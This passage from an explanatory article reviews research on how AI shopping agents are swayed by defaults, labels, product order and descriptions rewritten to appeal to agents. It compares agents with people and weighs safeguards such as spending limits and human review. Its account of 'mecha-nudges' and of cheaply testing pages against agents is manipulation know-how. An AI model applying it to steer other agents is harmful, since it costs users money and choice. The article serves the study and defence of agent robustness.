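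The 47–49% rate doesn't prove that the models had no preference between the products. Each product was the target in half of the runs, so a model that always bought the same loaf would also have chosen the target half the time. The default overrode any preference the models had.

These agents also magnify small influences because they always take the option with the highest probability. Suppose a model gives one loaf 51% and the other 49%. A preselected box that moves two points from the first to the second would change the purchase every time, for every copy of the agent. The same push would change few people's decisions, because their tastes differ and most of them aren't so evenly split between the two loaves.

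Agents may also treat a preselected option as a finished step. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave agents a form with a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Two of the models noted that the box was ticked and left it alone. One of them reasoned that it didn't need to do anything because the box was already ticked.

### What happens when the products differ?

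*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the similarity of the products matters. The team's software, ABxLab, alters web pages before an agent sees them. The agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in its basket. In some trials, ABxLab added a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" under one product's title. The team ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models.

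When the two products had the same rating but different prices, adding a sentence to one product raised GPT-5's chance of choosing it by 22 percentage points. When ABxLab made the prices equal too, the same sentences on the same pairs raised it by 53 points. For OpenAI's o3, the effect rose from 19 points to 48. So a good part of the effect in the grocery shop probably depends on the products being alike.

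Many of the sentences also gave the agent a reason to choose the product. The most effective one said that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. The next was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a price cut rather than a nudge. The order in which the agent viewed the products is a better example of a trivial detail. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it saw it first. Most of the other models favored the second product when the ratings matched, while GPT-5 showed no clear preference between positions when prices matched as well.

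### Does more reasoning protect an agent?

Many language models can reason in writing before they act, and users can turn this reasoning up or down. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026), Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues sent 3,600 agents built on six language models to the same grocery shop, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high. The table shows how often each group chose the target. The figures for people are converted from the original experiment's results.

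| Who chose | No nudge | Preselected | Social label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Ingendahl and colleagues) | not tested | 61–62% | 58–62% |
| Language models, reasoning off | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Language models, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Decision models | 47–49% | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened the effect of the social label, but models differed widely. With high reasoning, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default no longer had any effect on it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the social label 99% of the time with high reasoning and 91% without.

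Halimeh and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model override an automatic pull but also makes it give more weight to the information in a label. That is plausible, but following the label may not be a mistake. High customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose between two similar cartons of milk, provided the label is true. An agent that reasons more carefully may be better at noticing the only useful information on the page. Following the label becomes a weakness when a seller can use it whether or not it is true.

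The decision models showed the opposite pattern, with the default having a stronger effect than the label. Kaltenpoth and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies directly, because the instructions and software differed slightly.

### Are agents easier to sway than people?

Halimeh and colleagues report that their agents responded more to the nudges than the people in the original experiment did. The gap in the table is wide, and the comparison is more direct than most because both groups used nearly the same shop. The 1,561 people saw it in German, and their label mentioned customer recommendations instead of satisfaction. There was no group without a nudge, but each product was the target for half of the participants, so 50% is a fair baseline.

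A more important difference is that the people knew what they liked, while the agents were shopping for a user they knew nothing about. Someone who prefers dark bread will choose it whatever the shop preselects. A like-for-like test would have people shop for a stranger, or give the agents each person's tastes. The people were also only imagining a dinner with friends, so their 61–62% may not match what they would do with their own money.

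ABxLab's human comparison is narrower than its headline claim. Cherep and colleagues write that agents' biases exceed people's on every dimension they measured, but their 30 human participants saw only the product pairs with unmatched ratings and prices. On those pairs, the added sentences moved people's choices by 9.9 points. The 17 models averaged about 15 points, but nine of them were below the human figure. The effects of 50 points or more come from matched pairs, which the human participants did not see.

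The claim fits ratings better. People were 5 points more likely to choose the higher-rated product, and one model was 81 points more likely. But preferring a better-rated product is not obviously a bias, so it should not count as evidence that agents are easy to manipulate.

The idea that agents are "hypersensitive" comes from an earlier experiment with older models. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game in which players pay to uncover the contents of baskets and then choose one. It compared the models with people who had played the game in a previous study. People chose the default basket 51% of the time without the nudge and 88% with it. With the nudge, several models chose it about 100% of the time, while two stayed close to people, at 89–91%.

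Accepting the default was a good strategy in this game because the default was the basket with the most prizes before weighting by value. Most of the models that always took it earned slightly more than people did, though the difference could be due to chance. The models' response to suggestions is better evidence of a weakness. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the models 62–99%. GPT-4o earned as much as people did when there was no suggestion, but less when there was one.

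Some cues therefore sway some agents more than they sway people, especially when the agents know nothing about the user. The evidence doesn't support the general claim that agents are more susceptible than people.

### Pages written for machines

If agents respond to different details than people do, sellers have a reason to write for agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* uses the term "mecha-nudge" for a change to how options are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the page materially worse for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. A buyer who reads the reviews may ignore the phrase, while an agent may count it in the product's favour.

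A mecha-nudge leaves the agent free to choose, unlike prompt injection, in which someone hides a command that takes over the agent. It also differs from search engine optimisation, where a person still makes the final choice. Sellers may create mecha-nudges unintentionally by copying listings that sell well.

The study looked for mecha-nudges in more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass over each listing. The researchers then trained one model to predict that decision from the listing's text and another to predict it without the text. If q is the probability the first model gives to the actual decision and q₀ is the probability the second gives, the text contains

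$$\log_2\frac{q}{q_0}\ \text{bits}$$

of information that the machine can use. The sample had equal numbers of both decisions, so q₀ is about a half. Listings from before ChatGPT's release averaged 0.645 bits, which corresponds to a q of about 78%. Later listings had 0.143 bits more, which raises q to about 86%. For human readers, the usable information hardly changed.

When the researchers had an AI reword old listings, the figure rose by only 0.018 bits, so a general shift to AI-written text probably doesn't explain the increase. But the data are observational, and other things changed after 2022. More importantly, the figure measures how predictable the agent's decision is, and a firm rejection is as predictable as a firm selection. The 0.143 bits therefore don't measure extra sales.

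*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring that gain. In a mock shop with eight products per page, the researchers asked a language model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to shopping agents, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, while the best one added almost 24 points.

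Nobody showed the new descriptions to people, who might have liked them better too. Only one seller rewrote its description at a time, so the gain could disappear if rivals did the same. Still, a pension provider could easily try rewriting the page that the father's agent reads.

### Which limits have researchers tested?

User instructions can help a great deal. Cherep and colleagues told six models about the user's preferences. Expert recommendations had almost no effect when the user distrusted them, and the models almost always followed them when the user valued them highly. Other stated preferences, such as a tight budget, also tended to outweigh competing cues.

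Instructions do less to reduce the effect of position. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritise price reduced the effect of an "Overall Pick" badge but left some effect of position. If the father asks for the fund with the lowest fees, his agent has a real basis for choosing. If he asks for "a good pension", the order of the funds on the page may matter much more, though none of these studies tested pensions.

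Experiments have only partly tested **spending limits**. The newest models in Allouah and colleagues' study almost always stayed within a stated budget, but a badge can still determine which affordable product an agent buys. None of these experiments tested a limit enforced by a bank or payment service. Such a limit would cap the loss on a purchase but would not stop an agent from choosing a fund with high yearly fees.

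Tang and colleagues ran a small test of **review before purchase**. They had 22 people complete some tasks themselves and watch recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, completing others, on web pages that contained 16 kinds of manipulative design. Participants avoided a harmful default 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when reviewing the agent. Reviewing did better than working alone on ten of the 16 designs, equally well on four and worse on two.

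Much of that improvement may be due to the agent. On its own, Operator avoided all but five of the designs, and for those it stopped to ask the user. For three of those five, at least half of the reviewers let the harmful step go ahead, though only about a dozen people saw each design. Reviewers also tended to look only at what the agent had picked, so they might catch an unwanted subscription but would rarely notice that a nudge had led the agent to pass over a better product.

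Agents in the grocery shop could also check and change their basket before confirming, but the nudges still had large effects. Halimeh and colleagues suggest checking important purchases separately against the user's criteria and adding tags that show agents when a website has preselected something, but they tested neither idea.

**Differences between models** make agents harder to exploit reliably. In the mock shop, GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two columns. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top. A seller who has tuned a page for one model may gain nothing from another, or lose the advantage after an update.

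But when many people use the same model, a page that sways it can sway all their purchases at once. A seller can also test an agent far more easily than a population. Testing one small detail on people's pension choices needs some 40,000 choices, which would take about a year to collect even from a million homes. At the decision models' price, 40,000 shopping trips by an agent would cost about $48.
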